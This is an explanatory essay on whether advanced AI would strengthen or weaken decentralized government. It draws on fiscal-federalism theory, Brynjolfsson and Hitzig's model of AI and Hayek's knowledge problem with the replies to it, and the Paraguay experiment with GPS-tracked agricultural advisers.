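# Could Advanced AI Strengthen Decentralized Government?

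## The question, the terms and the two opposing arguments

In a decentralized system of government, states, provinces, counties or towns make some public decisions and raise some of their own money, while a national government handles the rest. Countries differ widely in how decentralized they are. Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart (2024) review the economics of decentralization in *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century*. They report that in 2019, subnational governments (all those below the national level) took 55% of tax revenue in Canada, 53% in Switzerland and 47% in the United States. The average was 20% across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and 13% elsewhere.

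New technology has shifted the balance before. *Decentralization in the Public Sector* (Wallis and Oates, 1988) tracks American state and local budgets from 1902 to 1982. The states' share of this spending grew from about 12% to about 40%, with nearly all of the growth before 1950. The car was one reason, because roads between towns require a government larger than a town. State spending on highways rose from $4 million in 1902 to $2.56 billion in 1952. The states mostly took on new services rather than work that towns already did.

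Advanced AI could repeat that pattern or reverse it. A town that cannot afford a lawyer, an engineer and a budget analyst might use software to do much of their work. But the best software comes from a few companies with enormous data centers, and national governments hold far more data than any town.

### Local governments and field offices

"Decentralization" covers arrangements that have little in common. *An Introduction to Decentralization, Multi-Level Governance and Intergovernmental Relations* (Boex, Williamson and Yilmaz, 2021), a guide for World Bank staff, describes three types. Under deconcentration, a ministry assigns work to its own regional offices. Under delegation, it assigns work to a semi-independent body such as a public corporation. Under devolution, the national government transfers authority, responsibility and money to local governments, which are usually elected.

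Boex and colleagues list four features of a local government: it is a legal body in its own right, its own political leaders have the final word on at least one public function in the area, it controls its own staff, and it draws up and carries out its own budget. A ministry's field office normally lacks all four. Its money is part of the ministry's budget, its staff belong to the national civil service, and the central government usually appoints its head. Residents who dislike a decision can appeal to the national head office, as the Dullah Omar Institute in South Africa notes, but they cannot vote the local officials out.

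So a ministry could give every field office an excellent AI system and leave the towns with no more say than before. Ministries have already blurred the distinction between moving work closer to people and giving local governments power. A 1999 law in Nepal gave local governments power over primary education, but the education ministry then handed the running of schools to committees at each school and kept the binding decisions and the distribution of money for itself. It justified this by saying that the committees were "closer to the people" than the elected councils.

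Real governments often fall between the types. The Dutch central government appoints mayors, and Ugandan local governments lack independent budgets. China is harder to classify. *Techno-Federalism* (Wu 2025) describes authority over AI there as more centralized than in the United States, yet says local governments have played a pivotal part in carrying out AI policy and experimenting with it. A Chinese city can therefore have considerable practical freedom that Beijing can withdraw.

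### Capacity, autonomy and relative power

Whether AI "strengthens" a local government depends on what one measures. *Capacity* is how well a government can carry out its tasks, such as issuing permits, collecting taxes or drafting rules. *Autonomy* is how far it can make and keep its own decisions without the consent of another government or a supplier. *Relative power* is its ability to act compared with that of others, such as the national government, a large company or an attacker.

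In an invented example, a town's two clerks need twenty days to issue a building permit. The province offers the town an AI model that runs on a server the province controls, and permits now take two days. The town has gained capacity but lost autonomy, because the province can rewrite the model's instructions, raise the price or switch the service off. If the council wants to allow apartment buildings that the province opposes, the permit system may no longer approve them. By then one of the clerks may have retired, and going back to paper would take months.

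The town's relative power may also have fallen, because the province now holds the permit records of every town that uses the server and can see where builders are heading before any council does. If the town had bought its own machine and run a weaker model on it, permits might take six days. The town would have gained less capacity but kept its autonomy. Its relative power would still depend on what others can do. A developer whose lawyers use a much better model could outmatch a town that works three times as fast as it used to.

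These effects also show up at different times. Within a month of the change, anyone can count how many days a permit takes. A loss of autonomy may not show until the town and the province disagree, so a study of a first year without disagreements could easily miss it. Boex and colleagues likewise treat legal authority and capacity as separate things a government needs, along with accountability to the people it serves.

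### Oates's decentralization theorem

The standard economic argument about which level of government should do what comes from *Fiscal Federalism* (1972), by the American economist Wallace Oates. He showed that without spillovers or economies of scale, local provision of a public good "weakly dominates" central provision, as *A Decentralization Theorem of Taxation* (2016) puts it. This means local provision is never worse, and it is better wherever people in different places want different things. A spillover is a benefit or cost that one place's services bring to the residents of another. Economies of scale exist when the cost per person or task falls as the number served grows.

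A little algebra shows how the pieces fit. Suppose there are *n* towns of equal size, each wanting a different amount of some service, and suppose a town's loss from getting the wrong amount is *b*/2 times the square of the gap. If the central government supplies the same amount everywhere, the best it can do is supply the average. The average loss per town is then (*b*/2) × *V*, where *V* is the variance of what the towns want. Now let every provider pay a fixed cost *F* before it can serve anyone. The center pays *F* once and the towns pay it *n* times. Local provision comes out ahead when

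(*b*/2) × *V* > *F* × (*n* − 1)/*n*

With many towns, the right-hand side is close to *F*. Suppose there are 100 towns and a system costs $200,000 to set up. The center should provide it if the poor fit of a uniform service costs the average town $150,000, but each town should buy its own if the poor fit costs $250,000. Much of the argument about AI concerns the size of *F* and who pays it.

A town deciding how much to clean up its river ignores the benefit to people downstream, so it cleans too little. Agrawal and colleagues describe a model by Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate (2003) in which local provision is better when such spillovers are weak and central provision is better when they are strong. *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"* (2007) identifies one exception. When towns acting alone spend more than the central government would, stronger spillovers can make local provision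 compare better with central provision.

The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that the center treats every place alike. Oates (2002), in *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism*, gives two reasons why it might. A central agency has trouble finding out what people in each place want, and political pressure for equal treatment makes it hard to give one town more than another even when the agency does know. AI is directly relevant to the information problem, which is close to Friedrich Hayek's argument that no planner can gather what people on the spot know, but much less relevant to the political one. Besley and Coate also analyzed a center that can tailor its services. In one version, a representative picked at random from one of two regions sets the service level for each. With no spillovers, the other region gets nothing, even if the representative knows its needs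 perfectly, because the representative gains nothing by providing for it.

Field evidence on whether local governments use their local knowledge well is mixed. Agrawal and colleagues cite a Bolivian reform that gave localities larger grants and more control over them, after which investment followed local needs more closely. In Malawi, village chiefs targeted rural subsidies more efficiently than a centralized formula did. In Pakistan, transferring irrigation management to local farmers' organizations coincided with more water theft and outcomes that favored large landowners. Giving local bodies better tools will not fix such problems and could make them worse.

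Most formal models have only two levels of government. *On the Optimal Allocation of Responsibilities* points out that a middle level, such as a state or province, may balance local fit against economies of scale. The same logic appears in debates about regulating AI itself. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a rule from economic theory that an issue should go to the most local government that can manage it and that bears the full effects of its own policy.

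### Training, inference and open weights

A modern AI model consists of a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a program that uses them. In *training*, the developer runs huge amounts of text, images or other data through the program and adjusts the weights until the results are good. This can take thousands of specialized chips, and the developer pays for all of it before anyone uses the finished model. *Inference* is running the finished model, and each use takes some chip time and electricity.

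If training a model costs *F* and each use costs *c*, the average cost over *m* uses is *F*/*m* + *c*. A model that serves a hundred million people spreads its training cost over many uses, while a town that trained one for 8,000 residents would pay nearly all of *F* itself. Copying a trained model, however, costs almost nothing. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share and that one person's use leaves no less for others, whereas chips are physical objects that a few firms dominate and that an owner can keep others from using.

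An *open-weight model* is one whose developer has published the weights, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter it. A town that downloads such a model doesn't have to pay to train it. It still needs *local compute*, meaning hardware it owns or controls that can run AI, and someone to maintain that hardware. This is also a fixed cost, though smaller than training, because the server must be big enough to hold the model whether it handles ten requests a day or ten thousand. With a closed model, a town sends its requests to computers run by the developer or a cloud company and accepts that company's terms. *Frontier models*, the most capable at a given time, are mostly closed, and open ones follow after a lag.

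### The two arguments

People who expect AI to help decentralized government argue that small governments do badly at many tasks because they cannot hire enough skilled people, and that AI makes expertise cheap. Schneier on Security's *Will AI Strengthen or Undermine Democracy?*, an essay by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, gives the example of state and local legislators, who have few staff and have long relied on lobbyists to help draft bills, but can now use an AI tool just as easily. On this view, open-weight models free a government from dependence on any one company, and local compute lets it keep its records at home and decide when to shut the system off. Local officials add *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that people use but have not written down and cannot easily pass on, such as which contractor always finishes late. A town that combines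 this knowledge with the model's general expertise can do work that once needed a provincial or national office. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025), by the same two writers, calls for American states to build public AI tools because states are closer to the people and deliver most services, and because the costs of training and running models have dropped steeply.

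The opposing argument starts with fixed costs. Only a few companies and national governments can pay for frontier training and the largest data centers, so everyone else uses what they supply, on their terms. Pooled data adds to this advantage, because an agency that links tax, health, land and police records can find patterns that no single town's files contain. *Algorithmic Governance in the United States* (2026) finds that federal AI relies on centralized data and commercial cloud companies and serves functions such as border control and taxation, while city systems serve everyday urban tasks. AI also makes it easier to process information centrally. A ministry that once had to trust local officials, because nobody at headquarters could read ten thousand reports, can now have a model read them all, so it has less reason to leave decisions to those officials. Fewer people are then able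 to object. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a comparison of government AI systems, finds that centralized ones face fewer institutions that can veto or constrain them. On this view, towns may well work faster than before and still lose power to the center. Schneier and Sanders share some of this worry. A review of their book, Schneier on Security's *Algorithmic Optimism, Democratic Reality* (2025), quotes their warning that AI will tend to concentrate political influence among a powerful elite unless democracies act to prevent it.

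The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because the one about cheap expertise mainly concerns governments' capacity, while the one about pooled data and central processing mainly concerns their relative power. In *The Smarter State?*, Agrawal and Fox (2026) expect AI to loosen the limits on information and administration that hold back state and local governments. They also expect it to strengthen economies of scale, which might favor larger jurisdictions with more data. They think this raises the value of cooperation between states.

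This kind of cooperation is called *pooling*, in which several governments share the cost of AI systems, hardware, data or staff. It is the obvious answer to high fixed costs, but past experience with it gives reason for caution. France required every town to join a body that provides shared services such as waste collection and water. Agrawal and colleagues cite one study of 36,000 French municipalities in which cooperation raised the average local tax bill by 35%. In another study they cite, rural towns that were forced to join lost services such as libraries, which the shared bodies moved toward bigger places. Towns that had joined voluntarily did not see the same effects.

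There is also a legal condition that no amount of hardware can satisfy. Under *preemption*, national law overrides state or local law, so a state with ample capacity can still lose the right to decide. The nine cases each bear on a particular step:

| Step in dispute | Case that tests it |
|---|---|
| AI lets a center use knowledge that once stayed with people on the spot | An economic model of central control, and a reply to it |
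| Local officials know things that a ministry's data lack | A field experiment with phones in Paraguay |
| New computing changes who holds power inside a government | American city governments in the 1970s |
| Cheap expertise reaches governments with few staff | Small American towns using AI today |
| An open-weight model on local compute is good enough for the work | Tests of such models on affordable hardware |
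| Local systems survive when the center prefers shared ones | Chinese cities that adopted models from the Chinese company DeepSeek |
| Pooling covers fixed costs without giving up control | Public compute in New York and California, joint purchasing by cities, and Japan's municipal cloud |
| A lag behind the frontier is tolerable | Cyberattacks on local governments |
| Subnational governments keep the legal right to decide | State AI laws in the United States and federal attempts to override them |

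## An economic model of when AI favours central control, and the reply to it

Much of the case for leaving decisions to local people comes from Hayek's (1945) essay about markets, *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. Hayek disagreed with economists who thought a central board could plan an economy if it had enough data. He granted that a panel of experts might have the best scientific knowledge. But running anything also takes what he called knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is idle, who has stock to spare, or which steamer is about to sail half empty. Practically everyone has some knowledge of this kind that others lack.

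Hayek thought people could not simply send this knowledge to the board. Compiling a statistic means lumping together things that differ in place and quality, and a decision may depend on those differences. Circumstances also change from day to day, so a board that collects everything before issuing orders will issue them too late. He concluded that the planner has to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot."

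The man on the spot still has to coordinate his decisions with everyone else's, and Hayek relied on prices for this. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of firms use less of it without knowing whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. Local governments mostly lack such a signal. A town can't learn from prices what the town upstream plans to do about flooding. Hayek's essay therefore supports only the half of the argument for local government that concerns local knowledge. It doesn't explain how local governments would coordinate their decisions, a problem central to a recent attempt to work out how AI affects his argument.

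### Headquarters, managers and ownership

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask whether Hayek's conclusion would still hold if AI could do all the cognitive work that people can. They model a firm with a headquarters and two local managers, who might run two cafés in a chain, to examine whether headquarters or the managers should own the cafés.

Ownership matters because whoever owns the café decides whatever the manager's contract leaves open. No contract can spell out how she should get to know her neighborhood's tastes, and no court could check whether she had. This is the theory of incomplete contracts, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig take from work by Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore.

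In the model, the parties first agree on who owns the cafés. Each then puts in effort that no contract can require, such as finding good local suppliers. Finally, they produce together and bargain over the proceeds. They work together whoever the owner is, so ownership changes only what each could fall back on if bargaining failed. A manager who owns her café and its ovens could carry on without the chain and still earn something from what she has learned about the neighborhood. If the chain owns the café, her fallback is zero, so she has less reason to learn. Everyone tends to put in too little effort, because each party bears the full cost of its own effort but collects only part of the gain. The better arrangement is the one that produces more effort overall.

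The bargaining follows a standard rule, the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it would add if the parties arrived one at a time in random order. For a manager, this puts a weight of one third on what her effort adds when all three parties work together, one sixth on what it adds when she works only with headquarters, and one half on what it adds when she works by herself.

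The model has two remaining quantities. The coordination gain, λ, is the factor by which the value of effort is multiplied when both cafés are under joint direction instead of just one, so a λ of 1 means coordination adds nothing. Local self-sufficiency, α, is what a manager's effort adds when she runs her café alone, as a fraction between 0 and 1 of what it adds when she runs it with headquarters.

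### When central ownership wins

Suppose an extra hour spent on learning local tastes adds $60 when a manager and headquarters run her café together, and α is 0.2, so that it adds $12 when she runs it alone. If she owns the café, these two possibilities give her an incentive of $60/6 + $12/2 = $16. If headquarters owns both cafés, working alone gets her nothing, but working with headquarters now brings the coordination gain, so her incentive is λ × $60/6, or $10 times λ. The remaining part, for all three working together, is the same in both cases. She therefore has more reason to make the effort under central ownership once λ exceeds 1.6. In general, central ownership yields more in total if

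λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so the effect on its investment always favours central ownership. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Central ownership can still be better when λ is too low to meet it, for instance if headquarters' effort matters far more than the managers'.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add Hayek's local knowledge as a second asset for each café. This asset is the manager's knowledge of the café, and nobody can run the café profitably without it. If the knowledge cannot be transferred, headquarters may own both cafés, but when it deals with one manager it can run only hers, because only the other manager knows how to run the other café. That part of the bargain therefore includes no coordination gain. Headquarters has the same incentives whoever owns the cafés, while the managers have stronger incentives if they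 own them. Local ownership then yields more however large λ is, which formally derives Hayek's conclusion.

AI changes the result by making local knowledge transferable. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe machines that turn paper archives into data, learn a skilled worker's habits from transcripts and eye-tracking, and find sales patterns that no shopkeeper had noticed. Once headquarters can hold both the café and the knowledge, the first condition applies again.

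Making knowledge transferable removes Hayek's reason for local ownership, but the reason for central ownership has to come from coordination. Conference slides by Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025) under the same title present an earlier version of the model with one entrepreneur, one headquarters and no coordination gain. In that version, when knowledge is transferable, either owner may be the better one, depending on whose effort matters more.

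Even a headquarters that could get hold of all the local knowledge might be unable to digest it. Let there be *N* managers, all alike, and let headquarters be able to process the affairs of only *K* of them. Central ownership then yields more if

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

This too is a sufficient condition and not a necessary one. The factor *N*/*K* is there because a headquarters that owns ten cafés but can keep track of two does harm to the other eight. Their managers have no café to fall back on and get no benefit from coordination either. With ten managers, λ has to exceed the following values:

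| Cafés headquarters can process, out of 10 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.6 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.2 | 8.7 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 1.24 | 1.73 | 2.22 |

At α = 0.2, a headquarters that can handle two cafés needs coordination to multiply the value of effort more than sixfold, while one that can handle all ten needs a gain of only about a quarter. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI is raising *K* quickly, since models can now take in hundreds of pages at once and retrieve information from far larger collections. They admit that using the same λ whether headquarters coordinates two cafés or ten is a strong assumption. They do not estimate λ or α for any real organization, so the model shows whether each change favours central or local control, but not where any firm, let alone any government, stands today.

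### Cookies, Walmart and a survey of factories

Their evidence comes mostly from shops. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each store when to mix dough, which varieties to push and when to hand out free samples. "The manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan," said Debbi Fields, the company's co-founder. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987. By 1991, its system generated each store's restocking orders, and managers at headquarters chose what every store carried.

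American retail has also become more concentrated. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter in 2017. The four largest firms' combined share rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite research in which firms that spend heavily on information technology grow larger.

Mrs. Fields and Walmart are good evidence that a head office can use computers to take decisions away from local managers. The figures on concentration are weaker evidence, because a big chain can still leave its managers plenty of discretion, and nearly all the change came before the kind of AI the model is about.

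Evidence from a broader set of firms is more mixed. Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2014), in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, matched a 2006 survey of plant managers with data on the technology used by about 1,000 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. The managers reported how much they could invest without head office's approval and who decided on hiring, new products and marketing. Plant managers had more freedom in firms with planning software that made company data easy to look up, but less in firms with data networks connecting their sites.

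Bloom and colleagues' explanation is that one technology makes it easier for managers to look things up, so they can solve problems themselves, while the other makes it easier to ask head office, so they pass problems up. A 60% increase in the spread of either technology was associated with a modest change of about 0.02 standard deviations in the managers' autonomy, although Bloom and colleagues regard an effect of that size as substantial.

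A modern AI system makes it easy both for local officials to find answers themselves and for higher levels of government to check their work. A town clerk can use it to look up drainage law instead of calling the province, and the province can use it to go through every file the clerk produces.

### How much local knowledge can move

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede several limits to their argument. People are still better at reading faces and voices, and at handling rare cases with little data behind them. Some decisions cannot wait for a message to reach the center and return. Laws may restrict the pooling of data or require a person to be in charge, and many people would rather have a human judge. Local decisions may also work better in turbulent periods. But Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect most of these exceptions to shrink as AI improves, and they point out that anyone who assumes lasting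 human superiority is rejecting the premise of the book they were writing for, which is about transformative AI. That answer is fair within the book, but the exceptions may cover much of the work of a government deciding how to use the AI available now.

Several critics argue that moving knowledge is harder than the model allows, even with very good AI. In *Context Engineering*, an essay from early 2026, a practitioner in legal AI objects that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig treat knowledge as either stuck in someone's head or fully usable at headquarters, as if none were lost in the transfer and it needed no upkeep. The essay's example is a young company that accepted risky contract terms for three years to win customers. An AI that learns from those contracts will treat the risky terms as normal unless a lawyer who was there explains which ones to ignore. A town's old permit files are probably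 full of similar compromises.

Even a partial loss could reverse the result. With ten cafés, α at 0.2 and full processing capacity, a λ of 1.4 exceeds the threshold of 1.24. If headquarters loses half of the gain above 1 because its copy of the managers' knowledge is patchy or outdated, λ falls to 1.2, below the threshold. The writer admits that the objection would fail if companies learned to train fast-changing expert judgment directly into their models.

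Local people may also have reasons to withhold what they know. Zou (2025), in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, lists truthful reporting and the gaming of metrics among the problems that planning with AI would still face. An official who suspects that the ministry will use her files to replace her can leave things out. The model does not include this possibility, because in it headquarters can own knowledge once it is transferable.

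Some knowledge does not exist until somebody tries something. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* gives the example of the Walkman, which Sony launched in 1979 although its own surveys suggested that nobody wanted a tape player that could not record. Similarly, a town that starts a night bus finds out whether people will ride it, and until then that information does not exist for a ministry to collect. A ministry could run its own trials, but it would have to be willing to let places differ. The phone experiment in Paraguay gives one measure of how much local knowledge is worth inside a working government.

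### Goldfarb's reply

Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, responds to the chapter in a published discussion, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*. He accepts that AI might centralize firms but argues that the opposite is also possible. In a franchise, he points out, the manual already covers many of the local decisions, while much of the unwritten, hard-to-transfer skill, in marketing and supply chains for example, is at headquarters. If AI makes that skill transferable, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock as well as a chain does, and might no longer need the chain. Small towns are in much the same position, since they know their own streets but often depend on a province or a ministry for specialists.

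Goldfarb also expects AI to let individuals and small organizations do what only large ones could do before. He cites an experiment in which people working alone with AI matched teams working without it on an innovation task. He expects AI to spread fast, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months and 40% of American adults under 65 were using generative AI by late 2024. He notes that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give no specific reason why more advanced AI should spread less widely. But his forecast depends on several companies continuing to compete, and he adds that it would help if regulation left room for open models. He also warns that wide access brings its own dangers, including cyberattacks.

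Brynjolfsson and Hitzig agree that if knowledge at headquarters moves outward, decentralization could become feasible where it was not before. But they argue that when local decisions depend heavily on one another, the advantages of coordination will still make centralization more attractive.

In the model, AI that equips small actors raises α, and the table above indicates how much difference this makes. With ten units and a headquarters that can process them all, raising α from 0.2 to 0.6 lifts the threshold from 1.24 to 1.73, so a coordination gain of 1.5 no longer guarantees that central ownership does better. But α cannot exceed 1, where the threshold is 2.22. If coordination multiplies the value of what each unit does by more than that, as it might on a shared river or a regional railway, central ownership does better however capable the local units become. For library hours or building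 permits, the gain is probably much smaller. The reply is therefore convincing for some services and not for others. It also assumes that α stays low, which Goldfarb expects AI to change.

His best example, sellers on Amazon's marketplace or Shopify, is harder to reconcile with Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model. These sellers share logistics, payments and data analysis, but each still owns its business and makes its own decisions. If a platform can provide most of the benefit of coordination without owning the sellers, a large λ is no longer a strong argument for central ownership. Towns could share a permit system in the same way, though they would risk some autonomy if somebody else ran it.

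The conference slides give a shorter answer to the idea that AI empowers the periphery as much as the center. The answer is "maybe," but single AI agents were beating complicated teams of agents. The studies behind this claim compared ways of organizing software for a given task in 2025. They are irrelevant to whether a hundred towns with good AI would govern better than one ministry with good AI, which depends on what people in those towns want.

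### From firms to governments

Goldfarb has misgivings about drawing sweeping conclusions about command economies from a model of a firm, and he leaves others to judge whether such conclusions are justified. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig treat politics separately. They worry that large firms will use their wealth to lobby and their AI systems to shape public debate, and they think the danger depends mainly on how well society holds power to account. The model could not prove that a national government should take over the work of towns.

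The most basic difference between the model and a constitution is the goal. The model has one total to maximize, everyone agrees on how to count it, and the parties choose the owner together at the start. Constitutions also divide power so that no single government can easily abuse it, and they let people in different places live under different rules. In Oates's theorem, differences in what people want count against central provision, but this model leaves them out.

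A larger total can also leave the local party with nothing. *The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy* (Brynjolfsson and Benzell, 2018) gives an example of a wholesaler and a retailer. At first each has knowledge the other needs, so they split the revenue equally. After subtracting the cost of effort, each is left with 3/32, for a total of 3/16. Digital technology then gives the wholesaler everything the retailer knows about local customers, so the wholesaler can hire the retailer for just enough to cover the retailer's effort. The total rises by a third, to 1/4, and the wholesaler gets all of it.

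This argument about bargaining power applies to governments more directly than the one about efficient ownership. A ministry has to listen to a town whose knowledge it needs, but no longer has to once that knowledge is in its own database. In the café model, the managers could insist on compensation before they gave up ownership, but a town whose powers come from an ordinary national law often can't block their removal.

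Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also assume that the managers cannot strike deals with each other. A manager can work alone, with headquarters, or with everybody. This may be reasonable for a café chain, but neighboring towns can often sign agreements among themselves, and the assumption affects the result a good deal. Go back to two managers, and suppose they can team up without headquarters and so multiply by λ what each could achieve alone. The weights in a manager's bargain are then one third for everyone together, one sixth for each possible pair and one third for working alone. The condition for central ownership changes from λ > 1 + 3α to

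λ > (1 + 2α)/(1 − α)

Deals among local units raise the threshold from 1.6 to 1.75 if α is 0.2, from 2.5 to 4 if α is 0.5, and from 3.4 to 13 if α is 0.8. The deals matter far more when the units are strong, so AI that made towns more capable would make it more misleading to assume that no deals occur. Tax bills rose after French municipalities merged services, which suggests that real towns do not coordinate as smoothly as a single owner would. The true threshold would therefore be below the second figure in each pair.

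Seabright (1996), in *Accountability and decentralisation in government*, develops a version of the theory of incomplete contracts for governments. Voters cannot write a contract that pays a government for making them better off, because no court could verify that it had, so they can only vote it out. A local government stays in office if its own residents are satisfied. A central government needs to satisfy enough localities, say a majority, so any one locality decides the election only when the others are evenly split. With 101 localities, each independently as likely as not to be satisfied, that happens about 8% of the time.

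A central government therefore has less reason to work hard for any particular place. In Seabright's model, large benefits that spill over between localities can make up for this, as can national office being worth much more to politicians than local office (more than twelve times as much in this example). The problem remains even if every locality wants the same policy and the center knows exactly what it is, so better information from AI would not solve it.

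Seabright notes that if courts could verify how well off each locality was, a constitution could reward or punish the central government accordingly, and the loss of accountability would disappear. AI could conceivably provide such a measurement, but somebody would have to choose the measure and run the system, and the central government would have a strong incentive to do both itself.

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, made the political objection in a 2023 column for Project Syndicate. He doubts that AI could do all the data collection and calculation that markets do, but argues that even if it could, concentrated power would still be a major cause for concern. His example is Stalin's starvation of Ukraine in the early 1930s, in which he says five million people died. By his account, Stalin had enough information and used it to extract as much grain as possible, rather than miscalculating.

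Acemoglu does not think markets alone will keep AI decentralized either. The companies leading its development are in the business of centralizing information, and a large share of humanity might get its information from the same model. He therefore suggests that people who value decentralization, as Hayek did, may now need regulation to protect it.

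## Paraguay's phone experiment: what local supervisors knew that the ministry did not

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model leaves open how much local knowledge is worth in a real government. *Information Technology and Government Decentralization* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2021) measures this in Paraguay's Ministry of Agriculture. It tests whether local supervisors knew something useful about their staff that the ministry's leaders did not, and whether the leaders could do just as well without that knowledge.

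The staff were agricultural advisers, who drove out to farms to diagnose problems, demonstrate methods and put farmers in touch with cooperatives and specialists. About 200 advisers served some 80 farmers each. They worked from small local offices, each run by a supervisor who also had farmers to advise. The farms were on average 12 kilometers from the office, so a supervisor couldn't easily tell whether an adviser was out visiting farmers or had gone home.

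In 2014 the government began giving advisers phones with GPS, which let supervisors see where an adviser was, how long he stayed and what he reported doing. Advisers earned nothing extra for additional visits, so the government hoped they would shirk less because their supervisors could see them. It could not afford phones for everyone, so somebody had to decide which advisers would get one.

### Choices first, then a lottery

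Before anyone had a phone, the researchers asked each supervisor in 46 of the larger offices to choose the half of her advisers who should get one, with the goal of increasing the advisers' effort as much as possible. They told supervisors that the ministry would probably use their answers but could not promise to, which gave supervisors a reason to answer seriously. The advisers did not know their supervisors had been asked.

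A lottery then divided these offices into three groups. In the first, every adviser got a phone, and in the second, none did. In the third, the advisers their supervisor had named got phones first, and their colleagues got them several months later.

Asking supervisors whom they would give phones to, and only then drawing lots, makes it possible to compare advisers with and without phones in two groups: those the supervisors chose and those they passed over. If supervisors know nothing useful, phones should have about the same effect in both groups. Had the ministry let supervisors hand out the phones, and had advisers with phones then visited more farmers, the reason could have been the phones or that supervisors gave them to their best people. An ordinary randomized trial avoids this problem, but it doesn't reveal whom the supervisors would have picked.

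Supervisors needed a rather particular kind of knowledge to choose well. In the model that Dal Bó and colleagues use, the share of farmers that adviser *i* visits is

*s*ᵢ = *μ*ᵢ + *β*ᵢ*t*ᵢ

Here *μ* is the share of farmers an adviser visits without a phone, *t* is 1 if he has a phone and 0 if he does not, and *β* is his response to being tracked, which can be negative if he resents it. A supervisor should pick the advisers with the highest *β*, who may not be the laziest. An adviser who would ignore the phone is a poor choice even if he visits few farmers.

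### What the phones changed

The researchers called farmers and asked whether their adviser had visited in the past week. In the comparison group, 27% said yes. Phones raised that share by 6 percentage points, or 22%. Visits did not get noticeably shorter, and farmers were somewhat more satisfied. Supervisors also received phones, but no local boss tracked them, and their visits to farmers did not increase. This suggests that the tracking, rather than the free calls or the camera, led advisers to visit more.

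Practically all of the improvement came from the advisers whom supervisors had chosen. Dal Bó and colleagues report a rise of 15.4 points for these advisers and a statistically insignificant fall of 3.6 points for the rest. The first figure may be somewhat too high. In their regression results, the difference between the two groups' responses is about 15 points, which would make the chosen advisers' rise about 12 points. Either way, the supervisors clearly had useful information. But the comparison covers only 94 advisers in 33 offices, and the data are consistent with a difference of about 5 to 25 points.

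Dal Bó and colleagues find little sign that supervisors made their choices succeed by pressing harder on the advisers they had picked. Chosen advisers with phones did not report more calls or meetings with their supervisors, and phones worked about as well in small offices, where nobody had made a choice to defend.

It is harder to establish what the supervisors knew. They tended to pick advisers who were younger, married and responsible for more distant farms. But these traits, together with sex, party membership and results from memory and personality tests, explained only a small part of their choices. Most of the supervisors' advantage came from things that data of this kind did not capture, which makes it a good example of tacit knowledge.

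But the supervisors may not have chosen impartially. All but one of those in the larger offices belonged to the governing party, and they were less likely to pick fellow members for tracking. J-PAL's *Using GPS-enabled Cellphones to Monitor Agricultural Extension Agents in Paraguay*, a summary by a research network that promotes randomized trials, raises the possibility of political motives. Supervisors may also have passed over party members because the phones seem to have affected them less, but the estimates are too imprecise to tell.

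### Supervisors against a ministry with data

Dal Bó and colleagues then used their estimates to simulate what would happen if the ministry gave phones to more or fewer advisers and chose them in different ways. They count the effect across all advisers, including those without phones. If a share *m* of advisers gets phones, then

total effect = *m* × average response of those who get them

When the ministry picks recipients at random, their average response is 6.4 points, however many phones it hands out. Giving phones to 75% of advisers therefore adds 0.75 × 6.4 = 4.8 points overall. If supervisors pick the 75%, the overall gain is 7.7 points, so the average recipient responds by a little over 10 points.

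At full coverage both methods give 6.4 points, because everyone gets a phone regardless of who would have been picked first. Knowing whom to pick also matters little when almost nobody gets a phone, because even a perfect choice affects very few people. The supervisors' advantage is greatest at about 53% coverage. An AI tool that costs almost nothing per extra user is likely to go to everyone, which would make a local official's knowledge of who needs it most much less valuable.

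Even so, local knowledge can show that full coverage is a mistake. If supervisors choose who gets phones, going from 75% to 100% of advisers lowers the total gain from 7.7 points to 6.4, because the last quarter visit fewer farmers when tracked. Local knowledge can also justify a program that would otherwise not be worth its cost. Suppose a phone is worth buying only if it adds at least 8 points to its owner's visits. A ministry that picks advisers at random expects a gain of 6.4 points per phone, so it should buy none. The half or so whom supervisors would pick first gain about 13 points each, so phones for them are worth buying.

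So far the ministry has known nothing about its own staff. The simulations also cover ministries that know more:

| Who gets phones first | What the ministry needs | Simulated result |
|---|---|---|
| Advisers picked at random | Nothing | 4.8 points at 75% coverage |
| Advisers with the most distant farms | Distances to farms | 2 points better than random at 50% coverage, but never better than supervisors |
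| Advisers whom supervisors prefer | The supervisors' choices | 7.7 points at 75% coverage |
| Advisers with the lowest predicted performance | Staff traits, and visit records for some of the staff | Better than supervisors at almost every scale |
| Advisers with the highest predicted response | Staff traits, and a pilot experiment | 9 points at 70% coverage |

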